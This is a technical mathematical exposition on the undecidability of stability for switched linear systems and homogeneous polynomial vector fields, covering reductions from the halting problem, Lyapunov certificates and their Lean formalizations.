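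These theorems are about boundedness and do not settle whether an algorithm can decide stability, which is the condition ρ < 1. An algorithm can compute ever better upper and lower bounds on ρ from the norms and eigenvalues of longer and longer products. If ρ is not 1, the bounds eventually show which side of 1 it lies on. If ρ = 1, the algorithm may run forever, unless some finite product attains ρ, in which case it finds an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 and stops. The finiteness conjecture of Lagarias and Wang states that some finite product always attains ρ. It is false for real matrices. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov proved in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable* that there are two 2 × 2 matrices for which every periodic order leads to the origin but some other order does not. The conjecture was still open for rational matrices in 2015. Ahmadi noted in 2011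 that stability of switched linear systems was conjectured to be decidable, but that the question was still open.

### Stable pairs without small certificates

A Lyapunov function V for a switched system must decrease whichever matrix acts, so V(A_i x) < V(x) for every i and every nonzero x. Engineers search for such functions in several families, including homogeneous polynomials of degree at most d. Polytopic functions are the largest of d terms |c_i · x| and have polytopes as level sets. Piecewise quadratic functions are the largest or smallest of d positive definite quadratic functions. If a switched linear system is stable, each family contains a Lyapunov function for it once d is large enough. Stable polynomial vector fields have no such guarantee.

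However, no fixed d is enough. Ahmadi and Jungers (2015), in *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, proved that for every d there is a stable pair of 2 × 2 matrices that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree up to d, no polytopic one with up to d facets and no piecewise quadratic one with up to d pieces. One of their constructions uses the pair

B₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], B₂ = α·[[1, 0], [1, 1]],

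with α just below the number α* ≈ 0.749327. At α*, no finite product attains the joint spectral radius. Products of length 2, 3, 5 and 8 can grow by factors of about 1.4006, 1.4089, 1.409245 and 1.409247 per step, but there is always a longer product that does slightly better. Divide both matrices by the value that ρ has at α*. At α* the pair then has ρ = 1, and for smaller α it is stable.

Suppose that polynomials of degree at most d were enough for every α below α*. As in Ahmadi's proof for his cubic family, rescaling these polynomials and letting α approach α* gives a nonzero polynomial V that never increases under either matrix at α*. V is also positive away from the origin. If it were zero at some other point, it would be zero in infinitely many directions, because products of the two matrices map any nonzero point to points in infinitely many directions. But a nonzero homogeneous polynomial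 in two variables can be zero in only finitely many directions.

Because ρ = 1 at α*, there is a trajectory on which V stays equal to 1 forever. Each step of this trajectory imposes a polynomial equation on its starting point. As these equations are added one at a time, their solution set can shrink only finitely often. Ahmadi and Jungers then find a finite product of the matrices that maps the remaining set into itself. This set is bounded and stays away from the origin, so the product has spectral radius 1. The product therefore attains ρ, which contradicts the choice of α*. The same argument covers the other two families, because their level sets also satisfy a polynomial equation.

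A numerical experiment illustrates how quickly the degree grows. In a second family, one matrix rotates the state by 90/k degrees and shrinks it slightly, and the other moves the first coordinate into the second and enlarges it. For k = 7, the enlargement is about 9.4 per cent, just enough to offset the shrinkage from seven rotations. Multiplying both matrices by 1 − 1/(1000k) makes the system stable, but the state then shrinks by only about 0.1 per cent over the worst eight-step cycle. No polynomial of degree below 24 is a Lyapunov function for this pair. Since the matrices are 2 × 2, this lower bound comes from the system and not from the SOS method.

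The margin has to be this thin. Ahmadi and Jungers state their theorem for this family with the factor 1 − 1/k, which is too small. At k = 10, with the enlargement chosen as in the experiment, both matrices have norm below 1, so x² + y² is a Lyapunov function. This does not affect the construction with α*.

The theorem also follows from undecidability, though in a higher dimension and without an explicit example. Whether ρ ≤ 1 is undecidable even for two 47 × 47 matrices. Suppose every stable pair of this size had a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree at most d. A pair has ρ ≤ 1 exactly if multiplying it by 1 − ε makes it stable for every ε between 0 and 1. So ρ ≤ 1 would mean that for every such ε, there are coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most d that is positive and decreases under both scaled matrices. Tarski's algorithm can decide this statement about real numbers, which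 contradicts the undecidability of ρ ≤ 1.

Ahmadi and Jungers also claim that no bound on the degree is computable from the entries of the matrices, but their argument does not establish this. As with polynomial fields, such a bound would make stability, here ρ < 1, decidable. Conversely, if ρ < 1 were decidable, one could compute a bound by deciding whether the system is stable and, if it is, searching until a Lyapunov function is found. The claim is therefore equivalent to the undecidability of ρ < 1, but the theorem they rely on concerns ρ ≤ 1. That theorem does imply that no computable bound works for a pair of matrices and all its scaled copies at once.

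### Fields with sines and exponentials

Arnold asked about differential equations, not about maps or switched systems. The closest result before 2026 was da Costa and Doria's undecidability proof for vector fields that may contain elementary functions. They also described a system for which, as Ahmadi reports, it is undecidable whether some parameter value makes a stable equilibrium unstable.

Elementary functions can make the problem undecidable because sin²(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. The term x²(1 − x)² in Ahmadi's reduction restricts a variable to two values, while sin²(πx) restricts it to the whole numbers. Adding a sine term for each variable to the square of a polynomial gives a function that has a zero exactly when the polynomial has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one exists. Without the sines, the question is whether a polynomial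 has a real zero, which Tarski's algorithm can decide.

The proof didn't carry over to Arnold's polynomial fields because a nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many zeros. No polynomial term can therefore restrict a variable to whole numbers while still allowing every whole number.

The other undecidability results did not close the gap either. Shevchenko and colleagues observe that each concerns either a system that is not a smooth vector field or a property of a single trajectory. For example, Graça, Buescu and Campagnolo proved in 2008 that no algorithm can decide whether a given solution of a polynomial differential equation exists for only a bounded time, whereas stability depends on all solutions.

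## Lyapunov stability of polynomial systems is undecidable

In 2013 Ahmadi and Parrilo asked whether stability is decidable for homogeneous polynomial vector fields. In a September 2026 preprint, Korda answers both this question and Arnold's for Lyapunov stability. Korda proves that, for some dimension N and odd degree D, no algorithm can take the rational coefficients of a homogeneous polynomial vector field of degree D in N dimensions and decide whether the origin is Lyapunov stable. Only the coefficients vary, as in Arnold's question.

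For each input n to a universal computing machine, the proof constructs a vector field Fₙ whose origin is Lyapunov stable exactly when the machine halts on n. Constructing Fₙ does not require running the machine.

### Stability as a bounded total

The origin of a homogeneous vector field is Lyapunov stable exactly when, for some number C, no trajectory ever gets further from the origin than C times its initial distance. If the origin is stable, there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within distance δ of the origin stays within distance 1. Every nonzero trajectory is a scaled copy of one that starts at distance exactly δ, so C = 1/δ works.

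In the planar cubic field of Liu and Fitzsimmons, the logarithm of the distance r from the origin changes by −1 + 5 cos 2θ per unit of angle, whatever the value of r. Similarly, in any dimension, after a change of time scale, the direction of the state follows its own equation on the unit sphere, and log r changes at a rate that depends only on the direction. Call this rate the *output*. The total output over a period of time is the change in log r, so the origin is Lyapunov stable if and only if the total output has one upper bound for all starting directions and all lengths of time.

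Korda's first step reverses this. It starts from any polynomial system dX/dt = P(X) in d dimensions and any polynomial output b(X), and builds a homogeneous field in d + 1 dimensions that adds up b. Write the new state as Y = (y, z), where z is a single number, and let X = y/z. Choose an odd number ℓ larger than the degree of P and larger than the degree of b plus one, and set p = z^ℓ P(y/z) and β = z^(ℓ−1) b(y/z), which are homogeneous polynomials. One field that does the job is

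dY/dt = |Y|²(p, 0) − (y · p)Y + |Y|²βY.

The first term moves X along the trajectories of P. The second cancels the change in length that the first would cause, and the third stretches or shrinks Y. Working out the derivatives gives

dX/dt = |Y|²z^(ℓ−1) P(X) and d(log |Y|)/dt = |Y|²z^(ℓ−1) b(X).

Because ℓ − 1 is even, the common factor is positive when z ≠ 0, so it affects only the speed. States with z = 0 do not move. The origin is therefore Lyapunov stable exactly when the total of b is bounded above over all finite pieces of trajectories of P.

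For example, let dX/dt = 1 in one dimension, with output 1 − X². The output is positive only while X is between −1 and 1, so its integral along a trajectory is at most 4/3. The corresponding planar field therefore never increases the state's distance from the origin by a factor of more than e^(4/3), or about 3.8, and the origin is Lyapunov stable. Negative output only brings the state closer to the origin. If the output were 1 everywhere, the integral would have no upper bound and the origin would be unstable.

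The rest of the proof constructs a polynomial system whose total output is bounded exactly when the machine halts.

### A machine that keeps restarting

The machine is a *register machine*, which has finitely many registers, each holding a natural number. An instruction either adds 1 to a register, or tests whether a register is zero and subtracts 1 if it is not. Such machines can carry out any computation.

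The bound has to hold for every starting state, and a machine that halts on input n may run forever from another configuration. A design that produces output at every step until the machine halts would therefore fail. Blondel and colleagues avoided this problem with Hooper's theorem, whereas Korda starts from the ordinary halting problem and changes the machine.

The modified machine runs the original one on input n with a limited budget of steps. If the budget runs out before the original machine halts, the modified one restarts by erasing its registers, loading n again and setting a budget 1 larger than the largest so far. Its output is positive only at a restart. If the original machine halts, the modified one stays in the halting state and never restarts again.

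A toy program with one register subtracts 1 repeatedly and halts when it finds a zero. On input 2, it halts at its third step. A second toy program, also with one register, adds 1 repeatedly and never halts.

The first program exhausts its budgets of 1 and 2. It restarts with a budget of 3, and by the fourth restart at the latest its budget is large enough for it to halt. In general, a program that halts after T steps restarts at most T + 1 times. The second program exhausts every budget, so it restarts infinitely often.

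### A differential equation that imitates the machine

The machine jumps from one state to the next, whereas the solution of a differential equation moves continuously. Korda's system therefore stores the machine's state twice, in lists of numbers a and b, which hold the record budget, the remaining budget, the registers and the label of the current instruction. A function H(a) gives the machine's next state. It is continuous and consists of absolute values, sums and products. The equations are

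db/dt = κ(θ)·max(u, 0)·(H(a) − b)³,

da/dt = κ(θ)·max(−u, 0)·(b − a)³.

The cube applies to each component separately. The variable u comes from a clock, a point (u, v) that circles the origin once every 2π units of time. The variable θ grows at rate 1.

During the *compute* half-turn, when u > 0, a stays fixed and b moves toward H(a). During the *copy* half-turn, when u < 0, b stays fixed and a moves toward b. A full turn therefore approximately performs one step of the machine. With only one copy, the target H(a) would change while the state was moving toward it. Using two copies is a standard way to simulate a step-by-step process with a differential equation. The new difficulty is that every error bound must hold for all starting states at once.

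A linear rule such as dy/dt = γ(z − y), with target z, cannot do this, because it only multiplies the initial gap by e^(−Γ), where Γ is the total of γ over the half-turn. With Γ = 50, a gap of 10³⁰ would still be about 200 million at the end. The cubic rule pulls much harder at large distances. Under it, the gap w satisfies dw/dt = −γw³, so 1/w² grows at the rate 2γ and is at least 2Γ at the end of the half-turn. The final gap is therefore at most 1/√(2Γ) wherever y started, which is 0.1 for Γ = 50.

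The total error must stay small over an endless computation. If the pull had the same strength in every turn, each turn could add the same small error, and the state would eventually drift onto the wrong instruction. The factor κ(θ) = 2²⁰(1 + θ²)² strengthens the pull as |θ| grows, so each half-turn adds an error of at most about 1/(1024(1 + θ²)). These errors sum to less than 3/1024, however long the computation runs. This bound holds for every initial θ. If θ starts at −1000, the pull weakens until θ reaches zero and then strengthens, but θ passes zero only once.

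Errors from earlier steps do not grow either, because each instruction adds a constant to some of the numbers or resets them. A register machine has no step like reading the next symbol in the digit code for a tape, which multiplies any error by 4. When a tracks a legitimate computation, it stays within 1/32 of the exact state during every compute half-turn.

The output is positive only when the clock is in a compute half-turn, the label is within 1/16 of the restart label, and u² + v², which stays constant, is between 1/2 and 3/2. If the clock's circle were smaller, the pull would be too weak for the error bounds, and if it were very large, a single restart could produce arbitrarily much output. On a circle of radius 1, each restart produces an output of exactly 2.

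If the clock starts on this circle and both copies start in the restart state, the program that never halts has an output of about 200 after 100 restarts, or roughly 5,000 turns. By then, the state in the final homogeneous field is e²⁰⁰ times as far from the origin as at the start. This factor keeps growing without limit, so the origin is unstable.

### Why garbage states are harmless

For the program that halts after three steps, the total must be bounded from every starting state, including states that encode no configuration. In such states, the registers may hold fractions or negative numbers, and the label may lie between two instructions.

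Two properties of H make these states harmless. First, in every state, the record budget decreases by at most the small errors described above. Second, H is exactly the restart rule near the restart label, so every restart that produces output begins a proper computation on input n with a budget larger by about 1. After four such restarts the budget exceeds 3, so the program halts and produces no more output.

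A garbage state can delay this but not prevent it. If the remaining budget starts at a billion, the machine may take a billion meaningless steps before it restarts. If the record budget was also a billion, the restart sets a budget of at least a billion and one, so the program halts after that single restart.

At most four complete turns produce output, and there can also be a partial turn at each end of the piece of trajectory. Each of these six turns yields less than 5/2, so the total is below 15. Korda's general bound is 3(T + 3), which is 18 here.

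Because the bound holds from every state, it also limits the effect of disturbances. The argument still works if the total disturbance is at most 1/256. For a larger disturbance, we can divide the time into pieces with a total disturbance of at most 1/256 in each, then apply the bound to each piece, whatever its starting state. For T = 3, the total output is therefore at most 18 plus 4,608 times the total disturbance. Every error in the next step of the proof counts as a disturbance of this kind.

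### Replacing absolute values and roots

The equations so far contain absolute values, but the theorem is about polynomials, so Korda replaces each |t| with √(t² + 1/L²), which differs from |t| by at most 1/L. A rational function cannot stay within a fixed distance of |t| for all t, because its ratio to t has the same limit at plus and minus infinity if that limit is finite, while |t|/t tends to 1 and −1. L grows with the state because an error in one factor of a product matters more when the other factors are large. L also grows with θ so that the sum of the errors over time is finite, at most about 0.003.

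To remove a root √D, where D is at least 1, the proof adds a variable w that is supposed to satisfy w⁴ = D, so that w² can stand in for the root. Using w² rather than w rules out the wrong sign. The equation

dw/dt = w·(dD/dt)/(4D)

keeps the ratio w⁴/D constant. If w starts out right, it stays right, but if it starts out wrong, it stays wrong. A trajectory with w⁴ = 2D, for instance, has w⁴ = 2D forever and runs a distorted version of the machine that could produce output endlessly.

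The proof subtracts a penalty from the output rather than correcting wrong values of the roots. Korda computes a polynomial W such that, apart from the small smoothing error, wrong values disturb the machine by at most E = W|R|, where R lists the differences w⁴ − D for all the roots. The penalty is (1 + θ²)E².

In the example with T = 3, the wrong values can add output at a rate of at most 4,609E: 4,608E through the disturbance and E through the output formula itself. The net gain is

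4,609E − (1 + θ²)E² ≤ 4,609²/(4(1 + θ²)),

whose total over all time is at most π·4,609²/4, or about 16.7 million. This is finite, which is all that stability requires.

A penalty proportional to E would not work, because its coefficient would have to be at least 4,609, and in general would have to be at least some number that depends on the halting time T, which no algorithm can compute in advance. A quadratic penalty eventually outgrows every linear gain, so the same formula works for all inputs. It also doesn't affect the case where the program never halts, because the trajectory that makes the origin unstable starts with the correct values of w and incurs no penalty.

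The equations are now ratios of polynomials. Multiplying the field and the output by a common denominator that is at least 1 everywhere makes both polynomial. This changes only the speed along trajectories, and the totals stay the same. The first step of the proof then turns the system and its output into a homogeneous field.

If the machine has k registers and the formulas contain J roots, the field has 2k + J + 10 dimensions. The dimension and degree do not depend on n, which appears only in the coefficients. Both are very large, and Korda does not try to make them small.

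### What the construction implies

Because halting corresponds to stability, no algorithm can confirm all the unstable fields. Nor can mathematicians prove instability in every case from a fixed set of axioms that proves only true statements. If they could, a program could confirm every unstable field by searching through all proofs.

The stable fields also have no computable bound on how far trajectories can travel. If a program halts after T steps, its first T − 1 budgets are too small, so a trajectory starting in the restart state passes through at least T restarts. Each restart adds 2 to log r, so the distance from the origin grows by a factor of about e^(2T). In the example this factor is about 400, while the upper bound in the proof has more than seven million digits. Since no computable function of n bounds the halting time, no algorithm can compute from the coefficients a number C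 that bounds this factor for every stable field.

Korda's fields have a hyperplane of equilibria, the states with z = 0, but Lyapunov stability is undecidable even when the origin is the only equilibrium. Another construction shows this. It adds two or three coordinates, more than doubles the degree and makes the state rotate so that only the origin remains at rest. The new origin is Lyapunov stable exactly when the old one is, but it is never asymptotically stable, because the new field has periodic trajectories arbitrarily close to it. The undecidability of asymptotic stability for homogeneous fields therefore needs a different proof.

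### Smaller dimensions and other kinds of stability

A separate supplement by Korda lowers the dimension to five, for some large odd degree. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, it uses a reversible two-register machine, meaning that each step can be undone in only one way. The origin is unstable if the machine halts and stable if it runs forever, the reverse of the earlier correspondence.

Therefore, no algorithm can confirm every Lyapunov stable field in five dimensions. If every stable field had a finite certificate that an algorithm could check, trying all possible certificates in turn would eventually confirm each stable field. So if the supplement is right, no kind of checkable certificate, polynomial or otherwise, covers all Lyapunov stable polynomial fields.

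In sufficiently high dimensions the two reductions can be combined, so that no algorithm can confirm every stable field and none can confirm every unstable field. Shevchenko and colleagues state this only on the condition that the two-register machine's halting problem is as hard as the general halting problem. The undecidability of the machine's halting problem is enough, because running the machine confirms every input on which it halts. Shevchenko and colleagues also show, by a reduction to degree three, that Lyapunov stability is undecidable even for cubic homogeneous fields if the dimension is large enough.

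The supplement also proves that GAS is undecidable for fields of the form F(x) − x, where F is homogeneous of some large odd degree D. A change of variables shows why subtracting x helps. If x(t) = e^(−t)z(t), then

dz/dt = e^(−(D−1)t)F(z),

so z follows a trajectory of F, but more and more slowly, and covers at most 1/(D − 1) units of F's own time. If F is Lyapunov stable with amplification bound C, then |x(t)| ≤ Ce^(−t)|x(0)|, and the origin is GAS. If F comes from a program that never halts, log r grows fast enough for one of its trajectories to reach infinity in finite time. A scaled copy that starts further out does so within the available time, so F(x) − x has a trajectory that escapes. Near the origin −x always dominates, so the origin is locally asymptotically stable in both cases and the construction gives no information about local stability.

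In two dimensions, the supplement shows that stability of homogeneous fields is decidable for all the usual notions. It builds on a 1983 paper by Samardžija. In polar coordinates a planar field of degree d has the form

dr/dt = r^d A(θ), dθ/dt = r^(d−1) B(θ),

where A and B are polynomials in cos θ and sin θ. If B is never zero, every trajectory circles the origin, and each turn changes log r by the integral of A/|B| from 0 to 2π. The origin is asymptotically stable if this integral is negative, Lyapunov stable if it is zero, and unstable if it is positive.

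The residue theorem of complex analysis expresses the integral as π times an algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. A computer can determine the sign of such a number exactly, whereas approximation alone could never confirm that the integral is exactly zero. For the field of Liu and Fitzsimmons, the integral is −2π.

If B is zero in some directions but not all, trajectories approach the corresponding rays. The origin is unstable if the motion along any of these rays is outward, and asymptotically stable if it is inward along all of them. If the field vanishes on a ray, stability depends on how quickly A and B go to zero nearby, relative to each other. If B is zero everywhere, the state moves straight along its ray, and only the sign of A matters. Quantifier elimination can decide all these cases.

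It is unknown whether any such method exists in dimensions three and four. Arnold's algebraic obstacle already appears in three variables, in a family of degree-five vector fields that Ahmadi and Parrilo mention, but it does not rule out an algorithm.

### How well established the results are

Korda attributes the results to two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and "takes no intellectual credit". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 formalized the main theorem in Lean, but not the supplement.

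Shevchenko and colleagues provide the strongest independent check, a second Lean proof that halting reduces to Lyapunov stability. It follows Korda's written argument but reuses none of his code, and it applies the construction to a five-register machine obtained from a universal machine in Lean's mathematical library. The proof has no unfinished steps and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Having two separately written formalizations also makes it less likely that the formal definitions depart from the usual meaning of stability.

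The claims in the supplement have less support. Undecidability of GAS for non-homogeneous fields also follows from the theorem of Shevchenko and colleagues, who have checked a stronger version in Lean. They also had their own proof that GAS is decidable for planar homogeneous fields, but left it out of their paper once Korda's supplement appeared. Only the supplement supports the result in dimension five, and therefore the conclusion that some Lyapunov stable fields have no checkable certificate.

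## Asymptotic stability of homogeneous systems can be confirmed but not decided

None of the fields in Korda's proof is asymptotically stable, so his theorem leaves open whether GAS is decidable for homogeneous polynomial fields. In a preprint of October 2026, Shevchenko and colleagues prove that it is undecidable. They show that there is an N such that, for every dimension n ≥ N and every odd degree d ≥ 3, recognising the GAS fields of degree d in n dimensions is complete for the recursively enumerable sets. So an algorithm can confirm that a field is GAS whenever it is, and every problem whose yes instances an algorithm can confirm reduces to this one. The halting problem is one of these, so no algorithm can decide GAS for these fields.

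The dimension and the degree are fixed, and only the rational coefficients vary. Homogeneous fields of even degree are never asymptotically stable, and solving the Lyapunov equation decides stability in degree one. In high dimensions the theorem therefore covers all the harder cases, which are the odd degrees from three up.

### How an algorithm confirms stability

The algorithm searches for the rational Lyapunov functions that every stable homogeneous field has, V = p/|x|^(2r), where p is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2r + 2. On the unit sphere the two Lyapunov inequalities become

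p(x) > 0 and 2r·p(x)·(x · f(x)) − ∇p(x) · f(x) > 0.

For a given r, Tarski's algorithm can decide whether some coefficients of p make both inequalities hold at every x with |x| = 1. The search tests r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first success. Some r succeeds if the field is GAS; otherwise no Lyapunov function exists and the search runs forever.

The planar cubic field of Liu and Fitzsimmons has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a search through polynomials would never stop. The rational search stops at r = 16 at the latest, because

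V = (x² + y² − (10/17)xy)¹⁷/(x² + y²)¹⁶

is a Lyapunov function. With ρ the distance from the origin and θ the angle, direct calculation gives

(dV/dt)/V = −2ρ²·(17 − 5 sin 2θ + 12.5 sin 4θ)/(17 − 5 sin 2θ),

and the numerator of the fraction never falls below 0.8.

### Stability as a negative mean rate

The proof of undecidability uses a criterion for GAS that does not involve Lyapunov functions. Like Korda's proof, it starts from the *radial rate*, the rate at which the logarithm of the distance from the origin changes in rescaled time. This rate depends only on the direction of the state. Let M(T) be the largest change in the logarithm of the distance over a period of length T, among all starting directions. Korda used the fact that the origin is Lyapunov stable exactly when M(T) is bounded above. The origin is GAS exactly when M(T) is negative for some T.

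If M(T) = −c for some positive c, then the logarithm of the distance falls by at least c in every period of length T, whatever the direction at the start of the period, so the distance tends to zero. Conversely, a GAS field has a homogeneous Lyapunov function V. In rescaled time, log V falls at least at some fixed rate and differs from a multiple of the logarithm of the distance by a bounded amount, so after a long enough period every trajectory is closer to the origin than at the start.

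As T grows, M(T)/T approaches a limit, the *largest mean radial rate*, and the origin is GAS exactly when this limit is negative. For the field of Liu and Fitzsimmons, whose radial rate is −1 + 5 cos 2θ, M(T) = −T + 5|sin T|. M(T) is positive for small T, but M(2π) = −2π, and the largest mean radial rate is −1.

The criterion gives a second way to confirm stability. An algorithm can compute M(T) to any accuracy by following trajectories from a fine enough grid of directions and bounding the numerical errors. By repeating this with larger T and greater accuracy each time, it eventually finds a negative M(T) if the field is GAS.

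The mean rate is less informative about Lyapunov stability. Under dx/dt = −r²y, dy/dt = r²x, where r is the distance from the origin, the state circles the origin, which is Lyapunov stable. Under dx/dt = r²y, dy/dt = 0, any state off the horizontal axis moves horizontally and reaches infinity in finite time, so the origin is unstable. The largest mean rate is zero for both fields. In the unstable one, the distance grows only in proportion to the rescaled time, so the mean growth of its logarithm tends to zero.

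Korda's fields also have a largest mean rate of zero, whether or not the program halts. His clock variable increases forever, so the direction of the state drifts toward the hyperplane of equilibria, where the radial rate is zero. Only motion that keeps returning close to its starting point can affect the largest mean rate. A program that restarts with ever larger budgets never does this, so the proof for GAS must encode an endless computation differently.

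### From a program to a vector field

In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem. He built on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Their theorem gives, for every program, a polynomial equation that has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the program halts. Shevchenko and colleagues rewrite this equation as a system whose equations contain the unknowns and their squares but no products of different unknowns. They remove a product gh by using 2gh = (g + h)² − g² − h², with a new unknown for g + h. The program's input appears only on the right-hand sides, so the number of equations and unknowns is the same for every input.

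Da Costa and Doria needed sines to restrict a variable to whole numbers, because no polynomial can do this. A Fourier series avoids the difficulty because its terms are already indexed by whole numbers.

**A Fourier coefficient.** Take the single equation n² + n = 2 and two angles φ and ψ, which together describe a point on a torus. Let D(φ, ψ) be the sum, over all whole numbers n and s, positive and negative, of

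(1/256)^(n²) · (1/2)^|s| · e^(i(n² − s)φ) · e^(i(n + s − 2)ψ).

The average of e^(imφ) over a full turn is 1 if m = 0 and 0 for every other integer m. Averaging D over φ therefore leaves only the terms with s = n², and averaging over ψ then leaves only those with n² + n = 2. The solutions n = 1 and n = −2 contribute 1/512 and 1/512⁴. If the equation were n² + n = 3, which has no integer solution, the average would be exactly zero.

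The average of D over the torus is its *constant Fourier coefficient*. All the weights are positive, so the contributions of different solutions cannot cancel. The construction works the same way with more equations and unknowns, though it needs more angles, and the coefficient is positive exactly when the program halts. Shevchenko and colleagues credit the idea of encoding such problems in nonnegative Fourier coefficients to Peter Buser and Bruno Scarpellini.

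If φ grows at the constant rate √2 and ψ at the rate √3, the point (φ, ψ) covers the torus evenly over time because √2/√3 is irrational. The time average of D along this single path therefore equals its average over the torus.

The rates are irrational, but the field must have rational coefficients. A pair of variables with

da/dt = −b(2a² − 1), db/dt = a(2a² − 1)

solves this. The sum a² + b² stays constant, and on the circle where it equals 1 the pair comes to rest only where a² = 1/2. There 2a equals √2 or −√2, so the field can use 2a as the speed of the angle.

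Additional coordinates compute D while the angles move. Most of D's factors are ratios of polynomials or theta functions, which are infinite series that satisfy polynomial differential equations. The degree of the factor that contains the right-hand sides would grow with the input, so a single oscillator replaces that factor, and the input affects only the coefficients of the oscillator's equation.

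However, these coordinates fail to compute D from most starting states, and stability concerns all starting states. Shevchenko and colleagues therefore define a finite list of tests, each requiring the time average of a polynomial in the state to be zero. For example, one coordinate should follow a theta function whose average is 1, so one of the polynomials is that coordinate minus 1. They prove that a trajectory computes D correctly if it keeps returning close to its starting point, does not grow too fast and passes all the tests.

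The proof must exclude every solution of the theta equations except the intended one. Solutions correspond to motion along horocycles, which are circles that touch the boundary of the hyperbolic plane. By a theorem of Dani and Smillie, this motion is either periodic or spreads evenly over a certain space. If it spreads evenly, the average size of the solution would be infinite, which would violate the growth condition. The tests then exclude the other periodic solutions.

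The last two tests are the real and imaginary parts of D. If the program runs forever, D averages to zero and the intended trajectories pass every test. If the program halts, D has a nonzero average, and no trajectory that meets the other two conditions passes every test.

New coordinates store a running total of each test. If a test's average is not zero, its total goes to infinity. On the intended trajectories of a program that never halts, the totals stay bounded, and a small scaling factor keeps them close to zero.

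Shevchenko and colleagues then add points at infinity, so that the state moves on one sphere and the totals on another. They define a reward that is negative where the state or the totals are at infinity and positive where the state is bounded and the totals are near zero. If the program never halts, an intended trajectory receives a positive reward forever, so the largest mean reward is positive. If the program halts, any motion that returns to its starting point stays at infinity on one of the spheres, so the largest mean reward is negative.

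The last step, like Korda's first, recombines direction and distance into a homogeneous field. If Y(v) is the desired velocity on a sphere and a(v) the desired radial rate, the field is F(v) = Y(v) + a(v)v. With the reward as the radial rate, F is GAS exactly when the largest mean reward is negative, that is, when the program halts.

This requires a single sphere, but the motion takes place on a pair of unit spheres. Adding a coordinate that equals 1 or −1 puts two copies of the pair on one sphere of radius √3, since the squared lengths sum to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Shevchenko and colleagues extend the motion to the rest of that sphere so that the only mean rate this adds is −1. Multiplying each term by a suitable power of |v|²/3, which equals 1 on the sphere, makes the field homogeneous.

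An algorithm can carry out all these steps without running the program. The input affects only the coefficients of the final field, not its dimension or degree.

The proof does not depend on borderline cases. In each unstable field on the large sphere, some trajectory has a mean radial rate above a positive constant that does not depend on the input. Stability also persists under small changes, because if M(T) is negative for some T, it remains negative when all the coefficients change by a small enough amount.

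### Lowering the degree to three

The field that comes out of this construction has some large odd degree. To lower it to three, Shevchenko and colleagues use products of the old coordinates as new ones. Take the planar field of degree five

dx/dt = (x² + y²)²(−x/8 − y), dy/dt = (x² + y²)²(x − y/8),

whose trajectories spiral into the origin, and let a = x², b = xy and c = y². By the product rule,

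da/dt = (a + c)²(−a/4 − 2b),

db/dt = (a + c)²(a − c − b/4),

dc/dt = (a + c)²(2b − c/4).

The new field is cubic. In general, a field of degree 2k + 1 in n variables becomes cubic if the new coordinates are all the monomials of degree k. Their derivatives have degree 3k in the old variables, and every monomial of degree 3k is a product of three monomials of degree k.

This rewriting alone does not preserve stability. The original field is GAS, but the new one has an equilibrium at (1, 0, −1), because a + c is zero there. No state (x, y) corresponds to this point, since x² and y² cannot be negative. The points that do correspond to a state, together with their mirror images through the origin, form the cone ac = b².

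Rewriting polynomial systems in monomials is a classical technique, and the new part of the proof is a correction that controls the states off the cone. With q = ac − b², it subtracts

K·(2qc, −2qb, 2qa)

from the cubic field, for a large enough number K. This correction is also cubic, and it comes from the gradient of q². It is zero on the cone, so the trajectories there do not change. Near the cone it pulls the state toward the cone, and farther away the state either reaches that neighbourhood or goes to the origin. At (1, 0, −1), for example, it equals 2K·(1, 0, −1), and subtracting it sends the state straight toward the origin.

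The corrected field is GAS exactly when the original one is, and the same holds for Lyapunov stability. An algorithm can compute K from the coefficients by quantifier elimination, without first determining whether the field is stable.

Lowering the degree raises the number of dimensions from n to the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, k). A field of degree 21 in 50 dimensions would become a cubic field in about 63 billion. Raising the dimension or degree is easier. Adding coordinates with dz/dt = −z³ raises the dimension without affecting stability, and multiplying the whole field by a power of the squared distance raises the degree. So if GAS is undecidable for one dimension and degree, it is undecidable for every odd degree from three up in every high enough dimension. Shevchenko and colleagues do not compute N, which is very large.

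### No computable bound on the size of a certificate

The theorem answers the question that Ahmadi and El Khadir left open. No computable function of the coefficients bounds the degree of the rational Lyapunov function, even for cubic fields in one fixed dimension, because stopping the search at such a bound would decide GAS.

For every computable function g, some GAS cubic field in N dimensions therefore needs a larger r than g gives. There are infinitely many such fields, because we could correct g on any finite list of exceptions and it would still be computable. In Ahmadi's cubic family the required degree also grows without bound, but one can compute a sufficient degree from the angle θ, which is impossible for GAS cubic fields in general.

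The argument applies to any kind of certificate that an algorithm can check and that exists for every GAS cubic field in N dimensions, including formal proofs of stability. If a computable function bounded the length of the shortest certificate for each field, an algorithm could decide stability by trying every text up to that length. The argument does not cover polynomial Lyapunov functions, because some GAS cubic fields have none. A computable bound on their degree would decide only which fields have a polynomial Lyapunov function.

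No computable function of the coefficients can bound how long a GAS field takes to converge, measured in the rescaled time in which the direction moves on the sphere. In a GAS field, M(T) is at most −1 from some settling time on, which means that every trajectory has come closer to the origin by a factor of at least e. If the field is not GAS, M(T) is never negative for T > 0. An algorithm that could bound the settling time could therefore compute M(T) at that bound to within 1/3 and decide whether the field is GAS, which is impossible.

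### What no search can confirm

If the search has tried a thousand values of r without success, the field may not be GAS or may need a larger r. No algorithm can recognize every field that is not GAS, since running it alongside this search would decide GAS.

For many fields, the answer is still easy to prove. A field is not GAS if the state stands still or moves straight outward along some direction, and quantifier elimination can determine whether such a direction exists. Since GAS is undecidable for homogeneous cubic fields, some of those that are not GAS must have no such direction.

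The search works because a GAS homogeneous field satisfies the Lyapunov inequalities with a margin, which leaves room for a rational approximation. A field that is only Lyapunov stable may leave no margin. For example, when the state moves in circles, any suitable V must stay constant along them, so a small error can make V increase somewhere. No one knows a search that confirms every Lyapunov stable homogeneous field.

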